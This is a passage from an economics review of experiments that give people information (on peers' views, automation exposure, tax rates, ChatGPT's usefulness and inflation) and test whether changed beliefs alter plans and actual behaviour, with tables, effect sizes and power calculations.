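Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) ran an experiment on misperceptions of other people's opinions. Saudi women at the time usually needed their husbands' support to work outside the home, and a husband might withhold it for fear that others would disapprove. The researchers invited married men in Riyadh to sessions of about 30 people, many of whom knew one another. Nearly nine in ten privately said that women should be able to work outside the home, but about three-quarters underestimated how many others in the room agreed.

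The signal was the true share in the session, calculated from participants' own answers rather than taken from an expert assessment. It raised sign-ups for the job-matching service by 8.5 percentage points. Three to five months later, the researchers phoned the men to ask what their wives had done since.

| Wife's job search, as reported by the husband | Control group | Informed group |
|---|---|---|
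| Applied for a job outside the home | 6% | 16% |
| Had an interview | 1% | 6% |
| Was working outside the home | 7% | 9% |

The differences in applications and interviews are statistically significant, but the difference in employment is not. About 380 of the 500 men answered the follow-up, so the employment estimate has a margin of error of more than 5 percentage points. The result is therefore consistent with either a modest rise in employment or no change.

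The husbands' reports may exaggerate the effect on job applications. A man who has learned that his neighbours approve of working wives may be more willing to admit that his wife applied for a job, even if she would have applied anyway. This is a poor explanation for the sign-ups, though, because the men had to give up a bonus to make them.

### Automation and training

Lergetporer, Wedel and Werner (2023), in *Automatability of Occupations, Workers' Labor-Market Expectations, and Willingness to Train*, examined whether workers skip training because they underestimate how exposed their occupation is to automation. In spring 2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT, they asked 3,012 employed Germans what share of their occupation's core tasks machines could do.

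Two-thirds of the workers answered more than 5 points below the Job-Futuromat score, and a fifth answered more than 5 points above it. The median answer was 20% in occupations that scored below 50% and only 30% in those that scored 50% or more, while the median score was 25% in the first group and 75% in the second. By this benchmark, the workers most exposed to automation were therefore the most mistaken.

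A randomly chosen group then saw the score for their occupation. Afterwards, all participants estimated the share of tasks in their own job that machines could do, which can differ from the share for the occupation as a whole. Among workers in high-scoring occupations, the average estimate was 30% in the control group and 43% in the informed group.

The table shows what the information did to these workers' stated plans.

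| Stated outcome, workers in high-scoring occupations | Effect |
|---|---|
| Chance of further training of at least 120 hours within two years | +4.6 points (from 37.6%) |
| Chance of retraining for another occupation within two years | +5.2 points (from 25.6%) |
| Share of wages they would give up during training | +2.6 points |

For further training, the pass-through is 4.6 / 12.9, or about 0.36 points for each point of belief. Workers in low-scoring occupations hardly changed their plans. Before the information, the more exposed group was the less willing to train, and the message removed most of that difference. (The difference between the two groups' responses is not statistically significant once Lergetporer and colleagues correct for testing several outcomes.)

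All three are stated outcomes. The survey recorded only one action, which was whether workers chose to see more information about courses, providers and funding at the end. About 39% did, and the share did not differ between the informed and control groups, which gives less reason for optimism. Perhaps workers felt they already knew enough about training. Or some may have raised their stated chance of training to fit the message they had just read, without becoming any keener to train.

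When asked what kept them from training, 45% of workers named money, 45% a lack of employer support and 35% a lack of time, and learning their occupation's score did not change these answers. It also did not lead them to choose safer occupations when asked what they would retrain for, probably because they had learned only their own occupation's score. In the United States, Golin and Rauh's figures on job loss did not change plans to retrain, so even the effect on plans may depend on the message or the country.

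### Taxes and working hours

Dur, Harms and Non (2026), in *Tax Misperceptions and Labor Supply*, studied a mistake that people can correct sooner. When someone in the Netherlands earns an extra €100, they pay tax on it and may also lose part of their allowances for rent, childcare or health insurance. The total share they lose is their effective marginal tax rate. This rate can be very low for people on small incomes and reach 80% to 90% at slightly higher incomes, where the allowances run out.

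In August 2024, the researchers asked a representative sample how much of an extra €100 they would keep. The 1,878 people in the final sample were wrong by 21 percentage points on average. People earning less than €2,000 a month overestimated the share they would lose by 28 points, so they thought extra work paid much less than it did. People on higher incomes slightly underestimated the share they would lose.

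A random group then read government figures on how much of an extra €100 people in three income bands typically keep. For example, people earning up to €2,000 a month keep €80 to €90. Two months later, the researchers again asked everyone about their tax rate and working hours.

| Initial belief | Effect on the average error | Effect on weekly hours |
|---|---|---|
| Tax rate too high | −6.0 points (p = 0.03) | +1.5 (p = 0.03) |
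| About right | No clear change | No clear change |
| Tax rate too low | −3.7 points (p = 0.06) | Less than −0.5 (p = 0.45) |

Economists compare responses like this using an elasticity, the percentage change in hours for each 1% change in the net wage. People who had overestimated their tax rate lowered their estimate from 70% to 63%, so they expected to keep 37 cents of an extra euro instead of 30, an increase of 23%. Their weekly hours rose by 7.6% from an average of 19.1. The elasticity is 7.6 / 23, or about 0.3, which is close to what other researchers have found by different methods.

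The estimate is less precise than that agreement suggests. With a p-value of 0.03, the range is roughly 0.1 to 2.8 extra hours a week. The hours are also self-reported in a second round of the same survey, and participants who remembered the message might have rounded up. However, the researchers predicted the result in advance, and a wish to please them is less likely to explain answers given two months later. The result is also more plausible in the Netherlands, where most workers are part-time and have a legal right to ask for different hours.

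Dur and colleagues conclude that the information reduced income inequality, because weekly hours rose by 1.8 among people on low incomes and stayed the same among others. They did not measure the change in earnings. The conclusion is reasonable if the effect on hours is real, but it is not separate evidence that the information had an effect.

Chetty and Saez (2013) found no average effect on work in a much larger American experiment. A random half of 43,000 people who received a tax credit for low earners had the credit explained to them in person. Some may have responded by working more and others by working less, which would cancel out in the average. Across all the Dutch groups, weighted by size, the average effect is only about a third of an hour a week.

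The effect on hours came mainly from people who said that health, care duties and study did not stop them from working more. In this group, those who had overestimated their tax rate worked about 2 hours more and reduced their error by 9 percentage points. Among people who faced such constraints, hours rose by a statistically insignificant 0.45 and the error fell by less than 2 points. In both groups, hours rose by a little over 0.2 for each point by which the error fell. As far as these rough estimates can show, hours rose little in the constrained group because its beliefs barely changed. The poorer boys in Jensen's study, by contrast, revised their beliefs and still left school.

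One explanation is that people who could not work more had little reason to remember the tax figures. But the researchers had not planned this comparison of beliefs, and they advise against reading too much into it.

### Plans and conduct compared

The table sets the latest outcomes side by side.

| Experiment | Latest outcome | Source | Time after the information | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
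| Jensen | Years of schooling | Reports, mostly confirmed by schools | Four years | +0.20 years |
| Bursztyn and colleagues | Wife applied for a job | Husband's report | Three to five months | +10 points |
| Dur and colleagues | Weekly hours of people who had overestimated their tax rate | Own report | Two months | +1.5 hours |
| Lergetporer and colleagues | Request for training information | Choice in the survey | Same session | None |
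| Lergetporer and colleagues | Chance of training in high-scoring occupations | Stated plan | Same session | +4.6 points |
| Jäger and colleagues | Job search and pay negotiation | Stated plan | Same session | Plans changed |
| *Determinants of College Major Choice* | Intended major | Stated plan | Same session | Small response to pay |

For majors, wages and training, the researchers did not measure later behaviour, so the table does not show whether information changed more than plans in those three experiments. The German workers, for example, may or may not have taken more courses. Experiments whose follow-up finds an effect may also be easier to publish, although the null result from Texas was published.

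The evidence on behaviour also varies in quality. Jensen's is the strongest, because he followed the boys for four years and checked with their schools. The Saudi and Dutch results come from a few hundred people each and depend on what participants said about themselves or their wives. Research without this weakness suggests that tax information can change how much people work. Kostøl and Myhre (2021) found changes in both earnings and hours when the Norwegian authorities wrote to people about how earning more would affect their benefits.

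In all three experiments that measured behaviour, people could take the next step soon and largely by themselves. The school year started a few months after Jensen's interviews, a job application needs no employer's consent, and Dutch workers can ask for more hours. The estimated effects were smaller for steps that came later or depended on other people. In Saudi Arabia, the increase was 10 percentage points for applications, 5 for interviews and 2 for employment. In the Dominican Republic, it was 4 points for returning to school and 2 for finishing. The smaller effects are too imprecise to prove this pattern, but it would be expected if some people who take the first step can't complete the rest.

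German workers who want to train need time, money and often their employer's support, so some who intend to train may not do so. If 15% of exposed workers would take a long course within two years anyway, the information might raise this to 17%, which is less than half the increase in their stated intentions. Researchers would need about 5,300 exposed workers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. The whole survey had 3,012 participants, so even a complete record of the courses they took would probably not have shown whether the information led more of them to train.

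## Expert assessments of AI, adoption and hiring

Expert assessments should be more likely to change what people do when they concern AI tools, because a worker can try a chatbot right away, whereas training for a new occupation takes months. Two teams tested this by showing people expert ratings and then tracking what they did. Humlum and Vestergaard asked Danish employees whether they had used ChatGPT, and Brüll and colleagues checked German tax offices' job advertisements.

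### Danish workers and ChatGPT

Statistics Denmark invited about 100,000 workers in 11 occupations, including journalists, teachers, accountants and software developers. About 18,000 completed the survey between November 2023 and January 2024. By then, 41% had used ChatGPT for work, and 21% had used it for a core job task.

On average, these workers already believed ChatGPT could halve the working time for 37% of the tasks in their occupation, although most were unsure of their answers. But among workers who thought it could halve the time for a task, only about 23% intended to use it in the next two weeks.

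The experiment compares 12,093 of the participants. Half saw their own answers for six tasks next to the expert ratings, with a sentence or two explaining each rating. The other half saw only a summary of their own answers. All of them then said which tasks ChatGPT could help them do in half the time, and which they intended to use it for. Two weeks later, 4,051 of them answered a second survey about what they had done.

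Humlum and Vestergaard calculate each worker's deviation as the share of the six tasks for which the worker expected large savings, minus the share for which the experts did. The table shows how the effect of the information varied with this deviation, with standard errors in brackets. A negative number means the information raised the outcome more among workers who had underestimated ChatGPT.

| Outcome | All | Men | Women |
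|---|---|---|---|
| Belief about own time savings, same day | −0.149 (0.012) | −0.092 (0.016) | −0.218 (0.020) |
| Belief about own time savings, two weeks later | −0.087 (0.024) | −0.086 (0.030) | −0.082 (0.041) |
| Intended use in the six tasks | −0.014 (0.013) | 0.003 (0.019) | −0.033 (0.015) |
| Actual use in the six tasks | 0.015 (0.019) | 0.034 (0.028) | −0.005 (0.023) |

The information reduced the deviation of participants' beliefs from the expert ratings by 14.9%. Humlum and Vestergaard report that 55% to 85% of the change in beliefs remained after two weeks. The coefficient in the table, 0.087, is at the low end of that range, at 56% of the initial effect of 0.156 among the same people. The information had no detectable effect on intended use, actual use, or interest in an information sheet on using ChatGPT at work.

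The 14.9% understates how far workers accepted the ratings, because the first question was about an average worker in the occupation and the later one was about the participant. In the control group, participants whose estimate for the average worker was 10 points higher gave an estimate for themselves that was only 7.35 points higher on average. If the same ratio applied to the informed group, its members closed about 20% (0.149 / 0.735) of the gap in their beliefs about the average worker.

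Workers whose answers already matched the experts' lowered their estimate of their own savings by 2.1 points after seeing the ratings, possibly because they found the experts too optimistic. For workers who had underestimated ChatGPT by 14 points, this drop cancels the gain from seeing the ratings (0.021 / 0.149). Workers who had missed three of the six tasks, an underestimate of 50 points, still raised their estimate by about 5 points, but the estimated change in their intended use was zero.

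### How much the null result rules out

To judge whether the experiment could have detected a plausible effect, Humlum and Vestergaard ask what would have happened if the correlation between beliefs and intended use in the control group were entirely causal. There, intended use rose by 0.181 for each unit of deviation, so they predict an effect of

0.181 × −0.149 = −0.027.

The estimate is −0.014, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.039 to 0.011. The interval includes the prediction, so the experiment can't rule out that the correlation is causal.

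However, this calculation combines the response to a belief about the average worker with a change in a belief about oneself. Dividing by 0.735 converts both to the same belief and gives −0.037, which is still inside the interval, but only just. The table repeats both calculations for actual use, with the figures for people who answered the second survey.

| Outcome | Prediction by the researchers' method | Prediction with matching beliefs | Estimate | 95% interval |
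|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use | −0.027 | −0.037 | −0.014 | −0.039 to 0.011 |
| Actual use | −0.016 | −0.021 | 0.015 | −0.022 to 0.052 |

The result for actual use is even less conclusive. The second survey had 4,051 respondents, but it would have needed between 25,000 and 44,000 to have an 80% chance of detecting effects as small as those predicted.

The study can rule out a strong response. Suppose the information persuades workers that ChatGPT could halve the time for ten more of their tasks. At the upper end of the intervals, they would plan to use it for about three of those tasks and actually use it for one or two. The true limits are somewhat looser, because this calculation treats the change in beliefs as exact. The study can still rule out that workers took up ChatGPT for five of the ten tasks, but not that they took it up for one.

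Even if the correlation between expected time savings and planned use were entirely causal, raising expectations would have produced little extra use. Men in the control group planned to use ChatGPT for 28% of the tasks where they expected large savings and 6% of the others. For women, the figures were 17% and 3%. Convincing someone that a task offers large savings would therefore raise the chance of planned use by at most 22 percentage points for men and 14 for women. Like the correlation, the experiment suggests that expected time savings play a small part in whether people use the tool, but it doesn't show that they play no part.

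### Barriers, and differences between women and men

Humlum and Vestergaard asked workers why they did not intend to use ChatGPT for tasks where they expected large savings. The most common reasons were a need for training (42%) and employer restrictions (36%). Fewer than 9% said they feared losing their job to the technology or becoming dependent on it.

Workers' plans to use ChatGPT, and their reasons for not using it, varied by job. Financial advisors had no plans to use it for 82% of the tasks where they expected it to save them a lot of time. For software developers the share was 35%, the lowest of any job. Employer restrictions were mentioned in 61% of financial advisors' explanations but only 5% of teachers' explanations, while 66% of teachers' explanations mentioned training.

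The need for training is surprising, since ChatGPT requires little technical skill. Some workers may have been reluctant to try it, because those who had never used it cited a need for training far more often than those who had. But 13% of the experienced users also cited it. They may have known how to write a prompt but not how to fit the tool into their work.

The researchers conclude that these or other barriers kept workers from acting on the time savings they expected. This is plausible, and informed workers who came to expect savings but still had no plans to use ChatGPT gave much the same reasons as everyone else. But the experiment did not remove any barrier. A worker who doesn't care about finishing a task sooner might also say that they need training, and the researchers could not tell from the survey whether training was the real obstacle. A stronger test would randomly offer some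 workers a course or their employer's permission along with the ratings.

Women were 16 percentage points less likely than men in the same occupation to have used ChatGPT for work, even though they expected almost the same time savings. Women responded more to the experts' ratings at first, closing 22% of the deviation compared with 9% for men. They had been less sure of their first answers, which would lead them to give the experts more weight, but this explains only a small part of the difference. After two weeks, the effect on beliefs was about the same for women and men.

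Women kept only a third of their initial revision, while men kept nearly all of theirs. Part of the women's initial revision may therefore have been due to anchoring.

Humlum and Vestergaard also report that the information made women more likely to intend to use ChatGPT. The net effect is positive only for women who had underestimated it by more than about 39 points (0.013 / 0.033), because those whose first answers matched the ratings lowered their intended use by 1.3 points. Women's actual use did not change detectably. As barriers to use, women more often reported needing training, while men more often mentioned restrictions and confidential data.

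### German tax advisors

Brüll and colleagues surveyed German tax advisors between November 2024 and April 2025. They wrote to more than 80,000 email addresses from the profession's official register and kept 1,736 responses. The response rate was low, at about 2%, but the sample resembled the profession in sex, age and region. Three-quarters of the respondents were self-employed, and the median office had nine employees. The head of such a small office can usually decide to use an AI tool without the permission an employee might need.

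The advisors estimated the share of core tasks that machines could do in each of four occupations. A randomly selected three-quarters of them then saw an animated chart with their own answers and the Job-Futuromat scores for two or all four occupations. The control group saw only their own answers. The last column of the table shows the average revision among those who saw all four scores.

| Occupation | Expert score | Share who had answered below it | Average revision (points) |
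|---|---|---|---|
| Tax clerk | 100% | 99.3% | +13.1 |
| Certified tax assistant | 80% | 93.9% | +12.2 |
| Tax advisor | 62% | 97.7% | +9.1 |
| Auditor | 57% | 89.1% | +9.3 |

The advisors ranked the occupations much as the experts did but gave lower figures. The high shares of underestimates for tax advisors and auditors are better evidence of real disagreement than the 99.3% for tax clerks. The score for tax clerks was 100%, so nobody could overestimate it, and even an answer of 95% counted as an underestimate. For the other two occupations, respondents could err in either direction.

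Many respondents seem to have raised their answers by a similar amount, however far they started from the score. If two respondents think machines could do 10% and 50% of a tax advisor's tasks, their answers are 52 and 12 points below the score. The updating formula predicts that the first will revise by more than four times as much as the second, if they are equally certain. Brüll and colleagues' estimates imply revisions of about 8 and 10 points, respectively, though the margin of error is wide. Respondents may have taken a general message from the chart, that machines can do more than they had thought, without giving much weight to the particular score.

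### Learning about one job from another

Some respondents saw scores for only two occupations, so the experiment can also measure cross-learning, which is whether scores for some occupations change beliefs about others. The table uses the paper's regression estimates to show how much the information raised the belief of someone whose initial belief about an occupation was 40%, compared with a similar person in the control group.

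| Belief about | Saw scores for clerks and assistants | Saw scores for advisors and auditors | Saw all four scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax clerks | +4.2 | +12.8 | +12.3 |
| Certified tax assistants | +4.7 | +9.8 | +10.3 |
| Tax advisors | +6.2 | +5.9 | +9.5 |
| Auditors | +4.0 | +3.8 | +5.3 |

People revised their beliefs about occupations they had received no information on. For tax clerks, they seem to have learned more from the scores for other jobs than from the score for clerks. Tax advisors may discount a score of 100% because they find it hard to believe that machines could do everything a clerk does. They may find a score of 62% for their own job easier to accept, and infer from it that a more routine job must score higher. Chance may also explain part of the difference, since these estimates have margins of error of several points.

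Because these beliefs move together, Brüll and colleagues don't report a separate pass-through for each occupation. They multiply each occupation's estimated pass-through by the average revision and add up the results:

total effect = Σ (pass-through for occupation × average revision for occupation).

### Plans, clicks and vacancies

The table gives the estimated total effects. The averages for planned hires and dismissals cover the next three years and are shares of the office's current staff.

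| Outcome | Average without the information | Effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Plans to adopt AI tools | 71% | +9.4 |
| Plans further training for staff | 76% | +5 |
| Clicked on a link about AI tools | 81% | +2.4 |
| Expected growth in revenue | 12.2% | +1.6 |
| Expected growth in profit | 10.4% | +2.6 |
| Expected growth in wages | 6.3% | +0.3 |
| Planned hires | 13.6% | No clear effect |
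| Planned dismissals | 23.1% | No clear effect |
| Posted a vacancy, April to August 2025 | 1.3% | +0.15 (−0.19 to +0.50) |

The advisors seem to have viewed automation as a way to serve more clients with the same staff. A government schedule fixes many of their fees, so a faster office earns more mainly by taking on more work. Qualified staff were also scarce, with more than three vacancies for every unemployed tax clerk in 2023. Some respondents said they would still hire clerks because clients want to talk to a person.

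The only adoption behaviour that Brüll and colleagues recorded was whether respondents clicked the link. They offered it to respondents who had not heard of AI tools made for tax work, and the information raised the click rate by about a quarter as much as it raised adoption plans in the whole sample. Even without the information, 81% clicked, which left little room for an increase. A click in the same session also shows curiosity more than a decision to buy software.

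The published estimates look more certain than the randomisation can justify. Brüll and colleagues report a p-value below 0.001 for a 1.6-point effect on expected revenue growth. But expected revenue growth had a standard deviation of 24 points, so with 1,736 offices, a simple comparison between everyone who saw any scores and the control group would have a standard error of about 1.3 points. An effect of 1.6 points would not be statistically significant in that comparison.

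The extra precision probably comes from the second-stage equation, which relates outcomes to predicted posteriors but, as written, does not control for priors. Because predicted posteriors depend mostly on priors, the estimates would then partly compare offices that already expected more automation with offices that expected less, and those offices may also differ in size, ambition or interest in technology. The check against a second regression doesn't solve this, because it uses the coefficient on the prior. The 9.4-point rise in adoption plans may therefore partly reflect these differences rather than a causal effect.

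The same problem affects the result for vacancies. At a rate of 1.3%, only about 23 of the 1,736 offices would have posted a vacancy. A simple comparison between informed and uninformed offices would have a margin of error of about 1.2 percentage points either way, nearly as large as the rate itself. The published interval is narrower, and Brüll and colleagues write that it excludes even moderate effects, but it still includes a fall of 15% and a rise of 38% relative to that rate.

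The vacancy data may also miss most hiring. If an office with nine employees followed the average plan, it would hire about 1.2 people in three years, so 100 such offices would make about 14 hires in four months. The researchers found vacancies posted by only 1.3 in 100 offices in that time. Many offices may hire through personal contacts, or hire less than they planned.

Four months is also a short time for a change of this kind. Some respondents had answered the survey only weeks before the period began, and the plans they described covered three years. An office that expects to need fewer clerks can wait until one retires and not replace them, so its vacancies would not fall for years. The linked records are good evidence against an immediate rush to hire or to stop hiring, but they provide little evidence about employment after an office has bought and learned to use the software.

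### Newer tools and newer experiments

The ratings in the Danish experiment described GPT-3.5, so its result applies to a far weaker tool than those now in use. Companies' use of AI has also grown. In Germany, 27% of companies used AI in mid-2024, according to the ifo Institute's *More Companies in Germany Using Artificial Intelligence* (2024). By 2026, the share had reached 54.5%, up from 41% a year earlier, according to osna.fm's *Artificial Intelligence Adoption Surges in German Business Sector*, which reports on a later round of the institute's survey.

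Outright bans on AI have become rare in Germany, judging by a May 2026 survey described in *Hardly Any Companies Forbid the Use of AI* from ZEW, a German economic research institute. If Danish employers have moved in the same direction, restrictions would stop fewer workers from using AI today than in 2023. But many firms that use AI use it little. In late 2025, Baumann, Cullen and colleagues asked 3,316 firms in 12 EU countries about their AI use for *Innovation without borders*. Only 9% reported significant use, while 32% used AI very infrequently and 30% did not use it at all.

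Repeating the Danish experiment now could give a different result, though it is hard to say whether the effect would be larger or smaller. Better tools and fewer bans make it easier to act on a favourable rating. But more workers have tried AI and may trust their own experience over an expert's view, and many of those whom a rating could persuade already use it.

A newer experiment suggests that information can change adoption when it reaches the decision-maker. In June 2024, Menkhoff (*Firms' AI Adoption*, 2024) planned to divide about 6,000 German firms into three groups. One would read about recent studies that found large productivity gains from generative AI, another would learn how many firms in its industry used AI, and the third would receive no information.

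*Belief Updating and AI Adoption* (Menkhoff, 2025) finds that firms that received information raised their estimate of how much AI could increase productivity, but were no more certain of it. A year later, informed firms were more likely to have adopted AI if the survey respondent had a lot of authority over decisions. This is the best evidence so far that research findings on AI can lead to its use, because the study measured adoption rather than plans, and did so after a long interval.

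One weakness is that the effect is for a subgroup, and the public part of the registration lists adoption as a main outcome but does not mention a split by authority. The share of German companies using AI also rose by about 14 percentage points in the year after the experiment, so many uninformed firms were adopting it too. The information may have led some firms to adopt AI earlier without changing how many eventually do.

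When firms learned how common AI was in their industry, those that already used it cut their prices, and those that did not yet use it became more optimistic about their business. Competitors' behaviour can thus change a firm's decisions even if its view of the technology stays the same.

Baumann and colleagues tested this kind of information on its own. They told half of the firms in their study what share of similar firms, at home and in Germany, France and Italy, had invested in AI. Firms had underestimated the share in their own country by 14 percentage points on average, and those told the actual figure closed about 35% of the gap. The informed firms planned to devote 10.1% of their investment over the next year to AI, compared with 8.3% in the control group. Each extra point in the share of domestic competitors that firms expected to invest in AI raised the planned AI share of their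 own investment by 0.57 points, while beliefs about foreign firms had no clear effect.

*The Innovation Race* (Cullen, Faia and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar experiment with about 3,000 Italian firms in spring 2025. It found no clear effect on plans to adopt AI, but plans to adopt robots rose by 6.7 percentage points. The AI result is compatible with that of the European study. The Italian study could not rule out a modest effect, and it asked whether firms would adopt AI at all, while the European study asked how much they would spend.

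Another problem with the Italian survey was that firms shown the figures appeared to have more accurate prior beliefs than firms that weren't, which is unlikely under random assignment. Some had probably gone back and corrected their first answers after seeing the figures, so Cullen and colleagues had to estimate the original answers. Brüll and colleagues had prevented this by not letting respondents return to the earlier page.

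Both studies of competitors measured only what firms planned to do. Cullen and colleagues may be able to track what firms later do, because 83% of firms in the Italian survey have taken part in at least two consecutive years, and the researchers could link their answers to tax and customs records. Those records would show whether the firms that planned to adopt robots later bought from companies that sell them.

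## Why a changed belief may not lead to action

Danish workers came to see more uses for ChatGPT but did not detectably use it more, and the poorer boys in the Dominican Republic learned that secondary school leads to higher earnings but did not stay in school longer. In other experiments, a corrected belief did change behaviour. To explain the difference, researchers have to find the step between receiving the information and acting on it at which the effect was lost.

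### The effect as a product

For a plan that people report straight after reading a message, the effect is the gap times the learning rate times the pass-through. An action usually comes later, when some of the change in belief has gone, so the formula needs a fourth factor:

effect on action = initial gap × learning rate × share of the change that lasts × pass-through.

Pass-through here means the change in action for each point of belief that remains when the person decides. Suppose the invented worker's gap is 40 points and the learning rate is 0.25, as before. By the time the training course opens for registration, 60% of the revision is left, and each remaining point raises the chance of enrolling by 0.2 points. The effect is

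40 × 0.25 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 1.2 points.

None of these values is unusually low, but an effect this small is very hard to detect. The table shows how many people a study needs in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect, if 20% of workers would enrol without the information.

| Assumption | Effect (points) | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| Values above | 1.2 | 17,400 |
| The whole revision lasts | 2.0 | 6,280 |
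| Learning rate of 0.5 | 2.4 | 4,360 |
| Pass-through of 0.4 | 2.4 | 4,360 |
| All three improvements | 8.0 | 390 |

Researchers can find out which factor is small by asking about the belief twice, right after the message and again near the time of the decision. The two answers separate the learning rate from the share that lasts, and the pass-through accounts for whatever those two factors don't explain.

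The formula describes one person, and multiplying averages can give the wrong answer for a group. *Homeownership and Attention to Inflation* found that American renters revised their inflation expectations strongly after receiving information but did not change their purchases of durable goods. Homeowners revised less, but bought more durable goods when they did revise. Suppose half of a sample has a learning rate of 0.4 and a pass-through of zero, and the other half has a learning rate of 0.1 and a pass-through of 0.4. The averages are 0.25 and 0.2, the same as the worker's, so multiplying them predicts an effect of 1.2 points. The true average effect is only 0.48 points, because the people who learn most do not change their behaviour.

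The gap and the learning rate also vary with inflation. *Tell Me Something I Don't Already Know* (Weber and colleagues, 2025) found that as inflation rose in advanced economies, households and firms became better informed about it and responded less to information from researchers. A message about inflation may therefore change beliefs less when inflation is high.

### Not knowing what a belief implies

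Galashin (2023), in *Essays on Economics of Beliefs*, gave expert forecasts of inflation and the exchange rate to credit card customers of a large bank, in an experiment with 2,872 people. The forecasts strongly changed their expectations, but neither their card transactions nor their stated plans changed as standard models predict. Forgetfulness or a lack of time might explain why people don't carry out their plans, but not why the plans themselves didn't change as predicted.

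Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026), in *What Would Jeeves Do?*, suggest that people may not know how to act on a belief. Someone who learns that inflation will be higher still has to work out whether to buy a car now, pay down the mortgage or move money out of a savings account, and may do none of these. If that is the obstacle, advice should change the pass-through from beliefs to actions.

A July 2026 survey experiment randomly divided about 4,000 Americans on Prolific into four groups. One group learned the actual rate of past inflation. Another talked to an AI assistant for up to five minutes about inflation and what it meant for their spending and saving. A third did both, and a control group did neither.

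Researchers can use four groups to separate the effect of advice on spending from its effect on pass-through. The table gives invented changes in planned spending for a case where the inflation figure lowers expected inflation by one point, with or without the conversation.

| | No inflation figure | Inflation figure |
|---|---|---|
| No conversation | 0% | +0.5% |
| Conversation | −2.0% | −1.0% |

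In this example, the conversation alone reduces planned spending by 2%. The inflation figure raises spending by 0.5% among people who had no conversation and by 1% among those who did. A one-point rise in expected inflation would therefore lower spending by 0.5% without the conversation and by 1% with it. The hypothesis is about the difference between these two effects.

In the experiment, participants mostly asked the assistant about their household budgets, and it generally recommended cutting back. This advice changed how participants' expectations translated into planned and actual spending. It had little effect on their uncertainty, their explanations of inflation or their understanding of economic concepts, so a better understanding of the economy doesn't seem to explain the change.

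Because Gorodnichenko and Heil randomised the advice as well as the information, this is good evidence that researchers can change pass-through. It is weaker evidence that people had failed to act because they lacked advice. The control group had no conversation with the assistant on another topic, so five minutes of thinking about a household budget might have had a similar effect. The comparison also needs a large sample. With 1,000 people in each group, a simple test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference between the two effects only if the difference is at least 0.18 standard deviations, which is larger than the effect of many messages.

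A different response is also not necessarily a better one. Economists usually expect people to buy sooner when they foresee higher inflation, so an assistant that tells them to cut back is encouraging the opposite response. The right advice depends on a household's income and debts.

*What households think monetary policy does* (2026) also suggests that people need to understand what news means for them to act on it. Among households that lacked both financial literacy and basic awareness of what the Federal Reserve does, the perceived effect of monetary policy on spending was essentially zero. But financial literacy was not randomly assigned, and people who lack it may also have less money to save or invest.

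### Help with the next step

Sometimes people know what they want to do but find it too complicated. American students who want federal money for college have to complete an application form, which had more than 100 questions at the time of the study. Bettinger, Long, Oreopoulos and Sanbonmatsu (2012), in *The Role of Application Assistance and Information in College Decisions*, tested whether the form itself kept students from low- and middle-income families out of college.

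The researchers worked with the tax preparation company H&R Block, whose staff already had much of the information that the form required. After preparing a family's tax return, the staff offered some families help with the rest of the form, which took about ten minutes, and told them how much aid they could expect. They gave other families the aid estimate and encouraged them to apply, but did not help them with the form.

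Of the final-year school students whose parents received the help, 36% completed two years of college within the next three years, compared with 28% of the control group. Families that received only the information did no better than the control group.

The result shows that help can have a large effect even when information has no visible effect. But it doesn't show that the information-only families changed their beliefs and then gave up because of the form. They may have paid little attention to the estimate, in which case their learning rate was low too. The help may also have worked partly by encouraging families, because a professional was taking their application seriously.

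Ten minutes of help from a tax preparer is also much more effective when a person needs to complete only one form to receive several thousand dollars a year. Danish workers named employer restrictions and a need for training as obstacles to using ChatGPT, and such brief help can't remove those.

Obstacles of this kind explain less about household spending, since someone who wants a new washing machine can simply buy one. Coibion, Georgarakos and colleagues (2023) found in *How Does Consumption Respond to News about Inflation?* that Dutch households bought more durable goods when information lowered their inflation expectations. Financial and cognitive constraints explained little of how spending responded. The households seem to have become more optimistic about their real income.

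### Unsure of the right response

People with no practical obstacle to acting on a belief may still respond weakly because they aren't sure how much it should change their decision. Enke and Graeber (2023) call this cognitive uncertainty. It is different from doubt about the belief itself. For example, a worker could be certain that machines can do 40% of their tasks but not know how much training that calls for.

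In their account, an unsure person mixes the best response with a default, such as the middle of the scale or whatever they would have done before thinking about it:

response = λ × best response + (1 − λ) × default,

where λ is 1 for someone who has no doubt about the right choice and falls towards 0 as doubt grows. Suppose the worker's belief rises by 10 points, and the best response is to raise the chance of taking a course by 5 points, a pass-through of 0.5. If λ is 0.4 and the default is to leave plans alone, the chance rises by only 0.4 × 5 = 2 points, and a researcher measures a pass-through of 0.2.

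Enke and Graeber asked people to value gambles and judge probabilities, and after each answer asked how sure they were of it. The less sure people were, the less their answers varied with the odds. To test whether doubt was the cause, the researchers made some problems harder, for example by describing a chance in two stages instead of one. This made people less sure of their answers, and the answers varied less with the odds.

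Enke, Graeber, Oprea and Yang (2024) extended this in *Behavioral Attenuation* to more than 30 experiments on subjects including saving, effort and taxes. In 93% of them, people who were less sure of the best decision responded less to changes in the relevant facts.

This seems a promising explanation for low pass-through, because it applies to almost any decision with several considerations. But it is an extrapolation from participants who solved small problems in a few minutes, with all the relevant numbers in front of them. Someone deciding whether to retrain has months to think and can ask a partner or a colleague, which may reduce the doubt or only add more considerations.

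### When the belief matters little

A weak response is not necessarily a mistake. In *How Do Households Respond to Expected Inflation?*, Jiang, Kamdar and colleagues (2024) asked people what they would spend now and what they would spend if they expected higher inflation.

About 74% of households said they would spend the same, typically because their budget was fixed or because expected inflation was irrelevant to their current spending. 20% said they would spend less, and 6% said they would spend more. If everyone who changed their spending did so by 5%, average spending would fall by only 0.2 × 5% − 0.06 × 5% = 0.7%, even though 26% of households had changed their spending.

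A household that spends nearly everything on rent, food and transport has few purchases to bring forward or put off, so neither advice nor a more credible forecast would raise the pass-through much. But people gave these reasons for hypothetical choices, and someone who says "my budget is fixed" may not have thought about how to change it. Gorodnichenko and Heil's results suggest that at least some budgets are more flexible than that.

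Beliefs affect other decisions only at certain moments. The Vanguard clients, for example, acted on their expectations only when they were trading anyway.

### How long the change lasts

How quickly a changed belief reverts depends on the form of the information. In *Stories, Statistics, and Memory*, Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2024) gave people either a statistic summarising many reviews of a product or a story about one customer's experience. A day later, the statistic's effect on beliefs had faded by 73% and the story's by 32%.

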